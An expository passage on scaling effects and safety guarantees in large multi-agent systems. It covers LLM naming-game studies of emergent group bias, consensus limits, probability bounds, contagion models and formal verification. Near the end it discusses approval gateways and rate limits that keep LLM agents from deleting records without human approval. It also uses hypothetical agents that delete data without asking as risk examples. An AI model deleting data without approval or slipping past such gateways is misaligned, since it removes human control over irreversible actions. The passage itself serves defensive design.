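Agents can also form a common habit without seeing the whole population. Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026). Two randomly chosen agents meet, and each picks one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers its last five meetings and is not told that it belongs to a larger group. The researchers used eleven pairs of words with social meaning, such as "man" and "woman", and four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Microsoft's Phi-4, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

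Calling an LLM for every choice in a large population would be too expensive. Because an agent that remembers at most five meetings has only 1,365 possible memories, Flint and colleagues recorded the model's probabilities for the two words for each memory in a table. Simulated agents then chose words using these probabilities, without calling the model again. This allowed simulations of up to a million agents, according to Quadir, who described the study for City St George's, University of London.

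In the preprint of the same title, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) checked the shortcut against text that Phi-4 generated. The two methods differed significantly for four of 64 possible memories, and chance alone would produce about three such differences. Groups of live models also settled on each word about as often as the simulated groups did.

The simulations showed three effects of interaction. Some groups amplified a preference that their members already had. Others developed a preference that their members had lacked, and reliably settled on the same word. Others reversed a preference and settled on the word that their members had initially disfavoured. The word a population settled on could depend on the model. For "her" and "his", the four models had nearly identical individual preferences, but populations of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her" while those of GPT-4o and Llama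 settled on "his".

Larger groups were more predictable for every model and word pair. Individual GPT-4o agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three that reached a consensus chose "African" 60% of the time. This rose to 72% for groups of ten, 98% for groups of a hundred and nearly 100% for groups of a thousand. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White". Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", and this preference reversed only in groups of six or more, so tests with five or fewer agents would have missed the reversal.

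The mean-field limit explains why the outcomes become certain. Let x_k be the fraction of agents with memory k. Agents with memories i and j meet with probability x_i x_j, and P_k(i, j) is the chance that the agent with memory i comes away with memory k. The fractions then follow

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ x_i x_j P_k(i, j),

where the sum runs over all pairs of memories. In a small group, a few lucky early matches can decide which word wins. In a large one, such luck averages out, and the population follows the equations from its starting point, where all memories are empty, to the same consensus every time.

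That certainty depends on the starting point. For many models and word pairs, a consensus on either word is stable. In the preprint's calculations, this was true of all eleven pairs for both GPT-4o and Phi-4. A large population that had already settled on the other word would therefore probably keep it, even though a new population of the same agents would never choose it.

Every population consisted of copies of one model, and any two agents could meet. The results concern a mismatch between what agents prefer alone and what they settle on together, which may not conflict with human values. When agents gave short reasons for their choices in a variant of the experiment, preferences still emerged and grew stronger with group size, but the researchers have not yet established whether reversals also occur in this variant.

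### Is there a critical size for consensus?

In the naming game, larger groups usually agreed more reliably on one word. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, reported nearly the opposite, that LLM agents practically stop reaching consensus above a critical group size. Each agent chose between two meaningless letters after reading a list of everyone else's choices. The critical size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in tests with up to 1,000 agents. Models with higher scores on standard benchmarks tended to have larger critical sizes.

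Part of this effect comes from counting only unanimity as consensus. When all the others agree, an agent without bias still dissents with probability of about e^(−2c). A group of N agents then has about Ne^(−2c) dissenters on average, which is below one only if

c > ½ ln N.

If c were fixed at 2, the critical size would be 55, although 98% of a thousand such agents would still agree. Above the critical size, the average wait until all agents agree at the same moment grows exponentially with N. The longer wait matters if every agent must use the same message format, but not if a large majority is enough.

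For most of the models tested, c also fell as the group grew. That would be a more serious limit, because no lasting majority can form once c is below 1. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) repeated the measurement with six models and attributed the fall to how models process long lists. A three-to-one majority had the same influence at every list length, but a narrow majority had less influence in longer lists. When Itkin added a count of each opinion to the prompt, GPT-4o's conformity no longer fell as the group grew. Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model showed no fall even without the count.

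De Marzo and colleagues had tested a similar explanation and rejected it. When they asked models which of two letters was more common in a sequence, most did nearly as well with 501 letters as with 51, and some did better. They concluded that the decline came from the social nature of the task. Itkin also found that GPT-4o could identify the more common opinion in long lists when asked only that. These findings are consistent if GPT-4o can judge a long list when asked to, but does not do so reliably when asked which opinion it supports. In that case the limit is easy to remove, since an ordinary program can count the opinions.

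Measurements on newer models also suggest that the decline does not occur in every model. In the 2026 study of opinion pairs, conformity stayed level or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, while bias tended to weaken. For these models, a larger group is at least as likely as a smaller one to reach a lasting majority, but also somewhat more likely to get stuck on the opinion it is biased against.

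Even agents that never read a list can have trouble agreeing in large groups. In the naming game, Llama populations choosing between "less" and "more" reached consensus less often above a certain size. Flint and colleagues found that a consensus on either word was unstable in the mean-field limit. Large populations therefore stayed mixed, while small ones could still agree by chance.

De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, derived a condition for consensus in another version of the game. One agent proposes a word, and an LLM answers yes or no for the listener. After a yes, both agents drop all their other words. After a no, the listener adds the word to its list if it is new. Let π be the chance of a yes when the listener already has the word, and φ the chance when it does not. If two words compete in a very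 large population, the more popular one gains ground only if

3π − 2φ > 1.

The researchers simulated groups of 50 to 150 agents with three small open models and found no critical size. All three models could reach consensus, although some runs with Microsoft's Phi-3 had not finished when the simulation stopped. At the highest level of randomness, Phi-3 had a π of about 0.30 and a φ close to zero, just short of the condition. Its groups still agreed, but the condition is exact only for infinite populations, and larger groups might have remained divided. The experiment therefore cannot rule out a critical size above 150. Such a limit would need a different explanation from the one Itkin gives for long lists of opinions, because each listener in this experiment judged only one proposed word at a time.

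### Where the limit misleads

The equation for x assumes that every agent responds to the whole population. Suppose instead that the agents form a ring and each sees only its two neighbours, with c = 2 and no bias. If the neighbours agree, the agent copies them 98% of the time. If they differ, it picks at random. An agent's expected lean towards one opinion is then 0.964 times the average of its neighbours' opinions, so any overall majority shrinks by about 3.6% per round and eventually disappears. The ring ends up evenly split, in runs of about eight agents with the same opinion, whereas the mean-field limit predicts 98% agreement.

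Clustering can also make a split last. If a thousand agents form two groups of 500 with only a few links between them, each group can hold its own opinion almost indefinitely, even though an even split is unstable under the equation for the whole population.

A calculation based on the average agent can also be wrong when agents differ. Suppose half of the agents choose at random (c = 0) and the other half conform strongly (c = 4). The average conformity is 2, for which the equation predicts 98% agreement, but only 74% agree because the random half splits evenly between the two sides. Using a separate equation for each kind of agent corrects the error, provided each kind is numerous and the designer knows which kinds exist.

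Itkin tested how such errors depend on what the agents can see, using rules fitted to a DeepSeek model's decisions about spending and work in a simulated economy. When all agents received the same signal, the error of the mean-field prediction fell as 1/√N. When each community received its own signal, adding agents to the communities did not reduce the error. For spending decisions, it fell only as one over the square root of the number of communities, so with 20 communities, a million agents were hardly more predictable than a thousand. Itkin repeated the comparison with 13 sets of decisions from five developers' models and reported the same difference between shared and community signals in every set. Modelling each community separately repaired the prediction in 12 of the 13 cases, but for GPT-4o mini, the smallest model, it helped less than Itkin's criterion required.

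A shock that reaches every agent at once does not average out as the population grows. In the deletion example, suppose that on one day in ten a misleading notice leaves only 30% of the agents asking for permission, and that on all other days half of them ask. A population of a thousand or a million will then end up in the dangerous state on one day in ten. The equation correctly predicts the outcome from each starting fraction, but it cannot predict which starting fraction will occur. Shared shocks have the same effect in the common-shock model, where with ρ = 0.1 the fraction that fails varies as much among a million agents as among ten independent ones.

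The limit also doesn't rule out a disaster caused by a single agent. It describes fractions of the population, and one agent in a million is too small a fraction to affect the equations, even if that agent deletes the company's entire database. Even in the safe state of the deletion example, about 13 in every thousand agents are deleting records without asking at any given moment.

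## Bounds for systems in which each agent depends on few others

Mean-field equations describe populations in which any agent can meet any other. In many systems, each agent depends on only a few others. A warehouse robot, for instance, mostly has to avoid the robots in its own aisle. A safety guarantee for such a system can take into account the graph of which agents depend on which, and it holds for a finite number of agents rather than only as the number approaches infinity.

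### From messages to dependencies

These guarantees use a dependency graph, which has one node for each agent's failure. Each agent's failure must be independent of the failures of all the agents it isn't linked to, taken together. *Lovász Local Lemma*, a chapter of lecture notes on probability, gives a simple way to draw such a graph, in which two agents are linked if the same random input, such as a task or a tool's answer, influences both their results.

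The dependency graph can differ greatly from the graph of messages. On a ring where each agent receives one message from each of its two neighbours, an agent's result depends on three agents' inputs. Its list of inputs overlaps with those of the agents up to two places away, so it has four dependencies. After five rounds of messages, it has 20. In a star, one message from the centre to everyone links every pair of agents. Two agents that never communicate are also linked if they rely on the same search tool.

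Testing agents in pairs can miss links between them. In System A of Chen's three-agent example, any two agents fail independently, but the outcomes of two agents always determine the third, so a dependency graph without links would be wrong. The lecture notes include an equivalent example as a warning against this mistake.

If all agents work on the same task and some tasks are harder than others, every agent depends on every other, because the task is also an input. The bounds below therefore suit agents that work on separately drawn tasks.

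### A bound on the failing fraction

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the failing fraction of independent agents can rise above its average. Janson (2002), in *Large Deviations for Sums of Partly Dependent Random Variables*, extended it to agents with a dependency graph. The chance that the failing fraction exceeds its mean by t or more is at most

exp(−2Nt²/χ),

where χ can be one more than the largest number of dependencies that any agent has.

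The proof sorts the agents into χ groups so that no two agents in the same group are linked. An agent with 20 dependencies always fits into one of 21 groups, because its neighbours can occupy at most 20 of them. Failures within a group are independent, so Hoeffding's argument applies to each group. Combining the groups divides the exponent in the bound by χ.

With 10,000 agents and 20 dependencies each, the bound is about 9% for t = 0.05 and below 0.01% for t = 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bounds for 476 independent agents. If every agent depends on every other, χ is 10,000 and the bound for t = 0.1 is 98%, which is almost uninformative.

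A bound based only on the number of dependencies cannot be much better, because the agents might form blocks of 21 that always fail together, which would leave only about 476 independent units. But most dependencies are weaker than that. Janson notes that the method does not account for their strength, so the bound can be looser than necessary when they are weak.

Janson's bound can also be looser than necessary when dependencies are uneven. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 agents share a tool and all the others are independent. Then χ is 100, and the bound for t = 0.05 is 61%, which is too high to be useful. Treating the 100 agents as a single unit and applying Hoeffding's original inequality gives a bound of about 1 in 80 billion. *When Janson meets McDiarmid* (2021) improves Janson's bound for such cases and gives an example in which three of nine quantities depend on one another.

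For rare failures, Janson proved a sharper version. When p is small and N is much larger than χ, it is close to

exp(−(Np/χ)φ(t/p)), with φ(x) = (1 + x) ln(1 + x) − x.

The table gives both bounds on the chance that at least 1% of agents fail, when p is 0.001 and each agent has 20 dependencies.

| Number of agents | Expected failures | Basic bound | Bound for rare failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 99% | 51% |
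| 10,000 | 10 | 93% | 1 in 800 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 46% | below 1 in a trillion |

Neither bound is useful for a thousand agents. On average, 0.1% of the agents fail, so 1% or more of them can fail on no more than 10% of tasks, however the failures are related. Bounds that use sparse dependencies improve on that 10% only in larger systems.

### Whether a run without any failure is possible

An operator who cannot accept even one harmful act needs a different result. In a paper about colouring problems, Erdős and Lovász (1973), in *Problems and Results on 3-Chromatic Hypergraphs and Some Related Questions*, proved what mathematicians now call the Lovász local lemma. In its usual modern form, it covers events that each have probability at most p and are each independent of all but at most d of the others. If

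ep(d + 1) ≤ 1,

where e is about 2.718, there is a positive chance that none of the events happens.

The condition does not depend on N, so if p = 0.001 and each agent has at most 366 dependencies, a run without failures is possible with a thousand agents or a billion. The original version required p to be at most 1/(4d), which allows up to 250 dependencies per agent at the same p.

The chance that no agent fails can be positive but extremely small, and the general form of the lemma gives a lower limit on it. If some number x between 0 and 1 satisfies p ≤ x(1 − x)^d, the chance is at least (1 − x)^N. With p = 0.001 and 20 dependencies, this limit is 36.0% for a thousand agents, compared with a chance of 36.8% if they were independent. The limit shrinks exponentially with the number of agents, to about 1 in 27,000 for 10,000 agents and about 1 in 10^443 for a million.

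The lemma therefore does not guarantee that a large system is safe, but it shows that sparse dependencies hardly raise the chance of a harmful act. For the company's thousand agents, that chance is at most 64% if each depends on 20 others, compared with 63% if all are independent. The union bound gave an upper limit of 100%.

The lemma is more useful for choosing a design, where one good arrangement is enough. Suppose a company has 10,000 committees of ten agents and wants to assign one of two models to each agent so that no committee's members all use the same model. If it assigns the models by coin toss, each committee has a 1 in 512 chance of failing this requirement, so about 20 would be expected to fail. The lemma guarantees that an assignment with no failures exists as long as each committee shares members with at most 187 others, which holds if no agent sits on more than 19 committees.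 The company can find such an assignment by repeatedly picking a committee that fails and tossing new coins for all its members. Robin Moser and Gábor Tardos proved that redrawing the choices behind violated requirements in this way soon succeeds.

### Outbreaks below the threshold

When the reproduction number R is below 1, errors that spread between agents die out, and the graph limits how far they get first. One error leads to R others on average, those lead to R² more, and so on. The average outbreak therefore has a size of about

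1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

At R = 0.8, this is five agents, including the first. If the company's thousand agents together make an average of one initial error per task, about five agents per task end up in error.

An average of five does not rule out an occasional outbreak of thousands. Markbreit (2026), in *Percolation on Finite Graphs*, a set of notes from a course by the mathematician Michael Krivelevich, gives a bound on the largest one. Each link carries an error with the same probability, independently of the other links, and no agent has more than d links. An agent that has just been misled can mislead at most d − 1 others, because one of its links leads back to the source, so R here is d − 1 times the probability per link. If R is below 1, then with a probability that approaches 1 as N grows, no outbreak anywhere exceeds

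9 ln N/(1 − R)².

The logarithm appears because the chance of an error spreading far falls exponentially with the number of agents it reaches, while the number of places where this could happen grows at most with the square of N. To reach m more agents, an error has to cross m of the roughly m(d − 1) links it tries, although on average it would cross only Rm. An m proportional to ln N is enough to make this unlikely everywhere. *Observables of random spanning trees in random environment* (2025) gives a similar bound with an explicit probability: the chance that the largest outbreak reaches Ck ln N agents, for a suitable constant C, is at most 1/N^k.

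At R = 0.8, Markbreit's bound is about 3,100 agents in a population of a million, or 0.3%. Multiplying the population by ten would raise the bound by only about 520. For a thousand agents, the bound is about 1,550, which is uninformative because it exceeds the population.

The bound depends on the largest degree, so a single hub can make it useless. In a star of a thousand agents, the centre has 999 links, so the bound applies only if the probability that each link carries an error is below about one in a thousand.

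### Isolated cells

A designer can also limit the damage without knowing R, by dividing the agents into cells with no links between them. Suppose 10,000 agents form 500 cells of 20, and one error always spreads to its whole cell. If each agent independently makes a first error with probability p = 0.001, the chance that at least one cell fails is 99.995%. But each failure affects only 20 agents, and about ten cells fail per task on average. The chance that more than 5% of the cells fail is about 1 in 86,000.

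In a large enough system, even very unlikely failures happen in some cell. *The critical probability for percolation on finite graphs* (2026) uses this to show that a low spreading rate does not keep every outbreak small compared with a cell. For example, a cell of four agents has six links. If each link carries an error with probability 10%, all six do so in one cell in a million. Among ten million cells, this will almost certainly happen at least once, but the outbreak cannot exceed four agents.

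### One cause that reaches every agent

If all 10,000 agents receive a possibly flawed update to their model on the same day, the update becomes an input to every agent's result, so the dependency graph is complete. Janson's bound then gives almost no information. At p = 0.001, the local lemma's condition fails for groups of more than 367 agents, and for smaller groups the union bound already shows that a run without failures is possible.

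The limit on outbreaks can fail if the update makes all agents more credulous at once. If R is 0.7 on nine days out of ten and 1.7 on the tenth, it averages 0.8, but errors can still spread widely on the tenth day. Cells don't stop a flaw that arrives through the update, because it can reach all 500 of them without links. A tool that every agent calls can have the same effects, as can a shared model when the same misleading input reaches all its copies.

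An engineer who can identify the shared cause can bound its risk separately. In the common-shock model with ρ = 0.1 and p = 0.001, all agents fail together on 1 task in 10,000. On tasks without a shared outcome, the bound for rare failures still applies. For 100,000 agents with 20 dependencies each, the chance that at least 1% fail is therefore at most slightly above 1 in 10,000, and nearly all of that comes from the shared cause. To reduce the risk from a flawed update, the operator could install each update in one cell at a time and watch for failures before continuing.

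### Dense links and large losses

Links can also absorb damage. In banking, a bank that fails to repay its debts may cause its creditors to fail. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) proves that dense connections protect banks from small losses but expose them to large ones.

In their model, each bank must pay outsiders, such as depositors and employees, before it pays other banks. Suppose each of a hundred banks normally has $1 million left after paying everything it owes, and one bank suffers a sudden loss. The banks owe one another large sums, and a failing bank cannot raise money by selling its long-term investments. The table shows how many banks fail.

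| Network | Loss of $60 million | Loss of $120 million |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank owes every other equally | 1 | 100 |
| Ring | 59 | 100 |
| Ten separate groups of ten | 10 | 10 |

After a loss of $60 million, the first bank is $59 million short. In the complete network, 99 creditors share this shortfall and lose about $0.6 million each, less than their reserves. In the ring, the whole shortfall passes to one creditor, which absorbs $1 million and passes on the rest.

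The threshold is the sum of all the reserves, here $100 million. A loss of $120 million exceeds it, so in the complete network every bank uses up its reserves and fails. When the banks are in separate groups, 90 are untouched because the stricken bank's outside creditors, such as depositors, lose $110 million, compared with $20 million in the complete network. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that groups with weak ties between them also do better than the complete network when losses are large.

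If several banks suffer losses at once, the threshold for each loss is the total reserves divided by the number of banks hit. Two simultaneous losses of $60 million would bring down the complete network, although it can absorb either one alone. A shared cause can therefore make a safe network dangerous even if no single loss is larger than before.

Acemoglu and colleagues also found that measures based on eigenvalues, which work well for simple contagion, may not identify the most dangerous bank. They instead use a "harmonic distance" from each bank to the one hit by a loss. This distance is the average number of moves needed to reach that bank, when each move goes to a bank that owes the current one money, chosen at random in proportion to the debts. If the loss is large enough, every bank within a certain distance fails. In the complete network of a hundred banks, every distance is 99 moves,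 while weak ties between groups make some distances much longer.

These theorems describe a simplified model, and most assume banks of equal size. They apply to AI agents only where the burden can be divided. If an agent breaks down and leaves 60 jobs unfinished, a hundred well-connected agents with a little spare capacity can share them, whereas a separate group of ten might be overwhelmed. A false claim can't be divided this way, because an agent that passes it to 99 others gives each of them the whole claim.

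## Proofs that hold for any number of agents

The bounds so far treat each agent's failure as a single random event. An engineer who knows how an agent works step by step can sometimes prove more, for example that a requirement holds for any number of agents.

### Checking every state

In model checking, a program examines every situation that a system can reach. For the probabilistic version, an engineer describes each agent as a finite set of states and gives a probability for each move between them. Suppose an agent that is working finishes its task with probability 90% and becomes unsure with probability 10%. An unsure agent does harm with probability 0.9% and otherwise goes back to work. If x is the chance that a working agent eventually does harm, and y is the same chance for an unsure agent, then

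x = 0.1y and y = 0.009 + 0.991x.

The solution is x = 0.001, the failure probability of the company's agents. Model checkers solve equations like these for systems with millions of states.

Some choices, such as the order in which agents act, have no known probability. Engineers usually leave these choices open and compute the chance of harm in the worst case. *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* (Parker, 2023) describes extensions in which rational agents, each with its own objective, make the choices.

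The main difficulty is the number of possible combinations of states. A hundred agents with five states each have 5^100 combinations, or about 10^70. If the agents are interchangeable, we only need to count how many are in each state, which leaves 4,598,126 possibilities. Unlike mean-field equations, these counts are exact for a finite group. But a thousand such agents already have 42 billion possible counts, and a hundred agents with twenty states each have about 5 × 10^21. The counts also omit which agents are linked, so this method doesn't work for agents on a ring.

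Knowing how many agents satisfy a condition is enough to check all three criteria of system failure. *Compressing Correct-by-Design Synthesis for Stochastic Homogeneous Multi-Agent Systems with Counting LTL* (2026) uses a logic whose basic statements have the form "at least m agents satisfy p", where m can be one, a majority or any other number.

### Cutoffs and undecidability

Parameterized verification aims to prove a property for every number of agents N at once, whereas counting gives an answer for one N at a time. One such property, from *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is that two agents must never be in a restricted area together. Proving this is hard because there are infinitely many systems to check, as *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (2026) points out.

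For some systems, proving a property for every number of agents up to a cutoff proves it for all larger numbers too. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) notes that cutoffs exist only for certain classes of system. In *Parameterised Verification of Strategic Properties in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano (2020) studied an example with hostile agents. A radio user has 15 time steps to send three messages over four channels, and each attacker can jam one channel per step. A message has a 40% chance of getting through on a free channel and a 10% chance on a jammed one. The table shows the user's chance of success, calculated from these figures, when both sides play as well as possible.

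| Attackers | Chance that three messages arrive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 or more | 18% |

An extra attacker can always do nothing, so adding one never helps the user. Once four attackers have jammed all four channels, a fifth cannot make things worse. The cutoff is therefore five agents, including the user. Lomuscio and Pirovano's tool computed the limits for all numbers of agents in about 5 seconds, while checking the five-agent system directly took about 450 seconds.

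No program can determine, for every design, whether that design is safe for every number of agents N. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved this in 1986. If each agent stores one cell of a computer's memory, N agents can jointly run any program until it needs more than N cells. If failure is defined as the program halting, the system is safe for every N exactly when the program never halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether a program halts.

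The same construction shows why a system that is safe in tests of small groups can still fail in larger ones. A program might halt only after filling a million cells. Every group of up to 999,999 agents would then be safe, but a group of a million would fail. Apt and Kozen's result does not rule out proofs for particular designs, however. Researchers can restrict the designs they consider, or accept a method that sometimes gives no answer.

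### Swarms of robots that act partly at random

In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano (2019) chose a method that sometimes gives no answer. The designer describes one robot and its environment, each with finitely many states. A robot can act alone or together with the environment, and some actions involve all the robots at once. A scheduler chooses which action happens next, and chance determines its result.

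The designer then writes the requirement in a probabilistic temporal logic, which combines probabilities with statements about time. For example,

Pmax ≤ 0.01 [F<5 crash₁]

requires that robot 1 crashes within fewer than five steps with probability at most 1%, even if the scheduler does everything possible to make it crash.

The method covers every N by replacing the infinitely many possible swarms with one abstract model. This model tracks the exact states of the environment and of any robots named in the requirement. For all other robots, it records only which states contain at least one of them. With five states there are at most 31 such records, however many robots the swarm has. When a robot leaves a state, the record does not show whether others remain there, so the model allows both possibilities. The model therefore includes everything a real swarm can do, along with some behaviour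 that no real swarm could produce.

An upper limit on the probability of harm in the abstract model therefore applies to real swarms too. In the longer version of the work, *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano describe a procedure with three possible results. If the abstract model meets the limit, the procedure also checks the smallest swarms, and returns "true" if they all meet it and "false" if one does not. If the abstract model exceeds the limit, the procedure returns "FAIL", which means the limit may or may not hold for real swarms.

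In the 2019 example, robots leave a nest to look for food. A resting robot starts searching with probability 50%, and a searching robot finds food with probability 30% per step. Lomuscio and Pirovano tested several upper limits on the chance that the swarm brings back two units of food within a given time. For each time, the table shows the lowest limit that they proved to hold for any number of robots.

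| Time limit in steps | Chance of two deliveries is at most |
|---|---|
| 6 | 50% |
| 8 | 75% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 12 | 95% |
| 14 | 99% |

The abstract model had 277,593 states and took 48 seconds to build, after which each check took about a twentieth of a second.

These limits are correct but can be very loose. The robots in this model take turns, so one step is one action by one robot. Two deliveries require at least two decisions to search, two finds and two returns, so making both within six steps requires every action to succeed. The chance of that is at most 0.5² × 0.3², or about 2%, compared with the proved limit of 50%. The limit is so loose because the abstract model records whether any robot is carrying food but not how many are, so a single find can supply both deliveries. The limits also do not apply to a swarm whose robots all move at once.

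In another example, the risk does approach 100% as the swarm grows. Robots with sensors travel along a track and should stop between 19 and 21 units from the start. When one stops, it signals robots without sensors to stop too. The sensors can be wrong by up to two units, which gives each robot with a sensor a one-in-five chance of stopping too early, at 18 units. With seven such robots, at least one stops too early 79% of the time. The abstract model gives a limit of 100%, which is the lowest limit that holds for every N.

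A property may also fail in small groups and hold in all large ones. *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, by Lomuscio and Pirovano, gives a method that decides whether this happens for properties with a time limit, and finds a group size large enough for the property to hold. The method uses the fact that, for each possible action, a large enough swarm will almost certainly include an agent that takes it.

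These methods work for any number of agents, but only if each agent is simple, because the abstract model can grow exponentially with the number of states per agent. In the food example, the tool could not finish within 150 seconds even when a robot could search for just up to five steps, for food up to three steps away.

### Agreement among agents that may lie

Two 2026 studies extended proofs for any number of agents to more complex agreement protocols, but did not compute probabilities. *Modular Parameterized Model Checking of Threshold-Based Distributed Algorithms* (Eichler and Jacobs, 2026) starts with a simple vote. Each of n agents sends its choice to all the others, and an honest agent accepts a choice only if it receives at least n − t votes for it, where t is the largest number of Byzantine agents allowed.

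Suppose 333 of the company's thousand agents are Byzantine, so an agent needs 667 votes to accept a choice. Two honest agents could accept different choices only if they received 1,334 votes in total. The 667 honest agents cast one vote each, and the 333 Byzantine agents can cast at most two each by telling different agents different things, for a total of 1,333. The same argument works for every n above 3t.

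A full protocol combines several votes, and checking it as a whole soon becomes slow. Eichler and Jacobs instead verify each part and replace it with a simpler description in which all agents move at once. Their program checks that this description includes every outcome the original part could have. For a protocol with three nested parts, this cut the final check from 41 seconds to 0.03 seconds. That does not include the time spent checking the simpler descriptions, which an engineer still has to write by hand.

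*Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems* (Bertrand, Ghorpade and Rubin, 2026) studies protocols that may run for any number of rounds. It proves that no program can verify all such protocols, but its method still verified four well-known ones, including the way Raft chooses a leader. Each proof covered every group size within the protocol's fault limit and took less than 15 seconds. When the protocols were deliberately weakened, the method found a failure within seconds.

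Some of these protocols toss coins to break deadlocks. Bertrand and colleagues replaced each toss with an arbitrary choice, so their proofs of agreement hold however the coins land. But they could not prove that the agents eventually decide, because arbitrary choices can block a decision forever, which fair coin tosses almost certainly would not do. Extending the method to real coin tosses remains an open problem.

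### Why a line of cars can become unstable

Cars and drones have continuous positions and speeds, so a finite list of states cannot describe them exactly. Whether a guarantee for such a system still holds when more vehicles are added can depend on what information each vehicle uses.

Suppose cars travel in a line and each tries to stay 5 metres behind the one in front. A car accelerates at g + 2v metres per second squared when its gap is g metres too large and the car ahead is v metres per second faster. A single car following a steady leader settles smoothly at the right distance. But if the leader's speed rises and falls about every nine seconds, the error in each gap is 15% larger than in the gap ahead of it. An error of 10 centimetres in the first gap becomes 42 centimetres in the eleventh and 1.8 metres in the twenty-first. It first exceeds 5 metres in the twenty-ninth gap, so cars collide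 only if the line has at least 30 of them.

Reacting more strongly to differences in speed slows this growth but cannot stop it. Peter Seiler, Aniruddha Pant and Karl Hedrick proved in 2004 that the problem affects every linear control rule that keeps a fixed distance using only information about the car ahead.

One solution is to leave more space at higher speeds. In this example, adding the distance a car covers in 0.45 seconds (13.5 metres at 108 kilometres per hour) to each gap keeps errors from growing, however long the line is. Another solution is for the leader to broadcast its position and speed. If each car gives equal weight to the leader and the car ahead, each gap's error is at most 58% of the error in the gap before it. The cars can then stay close together, but a false broadcast would mislead all of them at once.

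### Promises between neighbours

In a compositional proof, an engineer shows that each agent keeps a promise as long as its neighbours keep theirs. For example, each agent might promise to send only correctly formatted messages as long as it receives only such messages. If there are no bad messages at the start, no agent can be the first to send one, because it would have to receive one beforehand. So none will ever appear, whatever N is and however the agents are connected.

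The argument doesn't work for promises to eventually do something. If two agents each promise to move once the other has moved, both can keep their promises by waiting forever.

Robots can use a similar method to avoid collisions. A barrier function is a quantity that is positive when the system is safe, combined with a rule that keeps it from reaching zero. Let g be the gap between two robots in metres. If neither approaches the other faster than g/2 metres per second, the gap shrinks by at most g metres per second, so after t seconds it is still at least

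g₀e^(−t),

where g₀ is the gap at the start. It can become very small but never reaches zero. Because this holds for every pair, it rules out collisions in a group of any size. Each robot also needs to watch only its surroundings. If its top speed is 2 metres per second, it can ignore any robot more than 4 metres away.

If robots can stop instantly, their safety constraints cannot conflict, because a robot that stands still satisfies its constraint with every neighbour. Real robots need room to brake, so the barrier function has to include braking distance. The proof doesn't guarantee that the robots reach their destinations, since they would be safe if they all stood still forever.

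Researchers have begun to train neural networks to learn barrier functions instead of designing the functions by hand. In 2024, Songyuan Zhang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained networks to provide both a barrier function and the agents' movements, and tested them in simulations with up to 1,024 agents. They proved that a single such function can guarantee safety for any number of agents if it satisfies the barrier condition in every possible situation. Training covers only a sample of situations, so the evidence that the trained networks are safe comes mainly from the simulations.

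Promises that hold only with high probability become less useful as the group grows. Suppose each agent breaks its promise with probability p on a task even when all others keep theirs. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of N agents breaks its promise is at most Np. For the company's thousand agents, this bound is again 100%.

*Probabilistic Tube-based Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems under Signal Temporal Logic* (Vlahakis, Lindemann and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for planning vehicle paths under random disturbances and demonstrates it with ten vehicles. The method surrounds each planned path with a safety margin that contains the disturbance with a chosen probability. If the disturbances are independent, the chance that all vehicles stay within their margins at a given moment is at least the product of these probabilities. For a joint probability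 of 95%, each of ten vehicles needs 99.5%, and each of a thousand needs 99.995%. With the general-purpose inequality used in the paper, each vehicle's margin would need to be about ten times as wide for a thousand vehicles as for ten.

### What can be proved about language-model agents

In principle, an LLM agent also has a finite number of states. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a 200,000-token context window has about 10^1,000,000 possible full contexts. No description small enough for a model checker can capture how the agent behaves in all of them.

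Researchers can verify some much smaller neural networks. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) studies groups of networks with memory and proves that verification over unlimited time is undecidable in general, so it checks runs of limited length. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) replaces learned policies with decision trees that imitate them, then checks the trees against requirements such as a collision probability of at most 1% over 200 steps. The results apply to the trees, and the original networks may behave differently wherever the imitation is imperfect.

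For LLM agents, a more practical approach is to verify the ordinary software around them. An engineer assumes that the LLM may request anything at any time and proves that the software blocks every action the rules forbid. Suppose all the company's agents have to send deletions through a gateway, a program that carries out a deletion only if a person has approved it. The gateway needs only a few states per request, so the engineer can prove that no deletion happens without approval, for any N and any LLM.

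Engineers can also verify rate limits. As in the example of the shared database, a limit on each agent may not be enough. A shared limit of ten deletions an hour holds for any N, provided that the gateway checks and updates the count in a single operation. Otherwise, a hundred agents could all see that one deletion is left and all go ahead. This fault can occur with as few as two agents, so a model checker would find it in a very small group.

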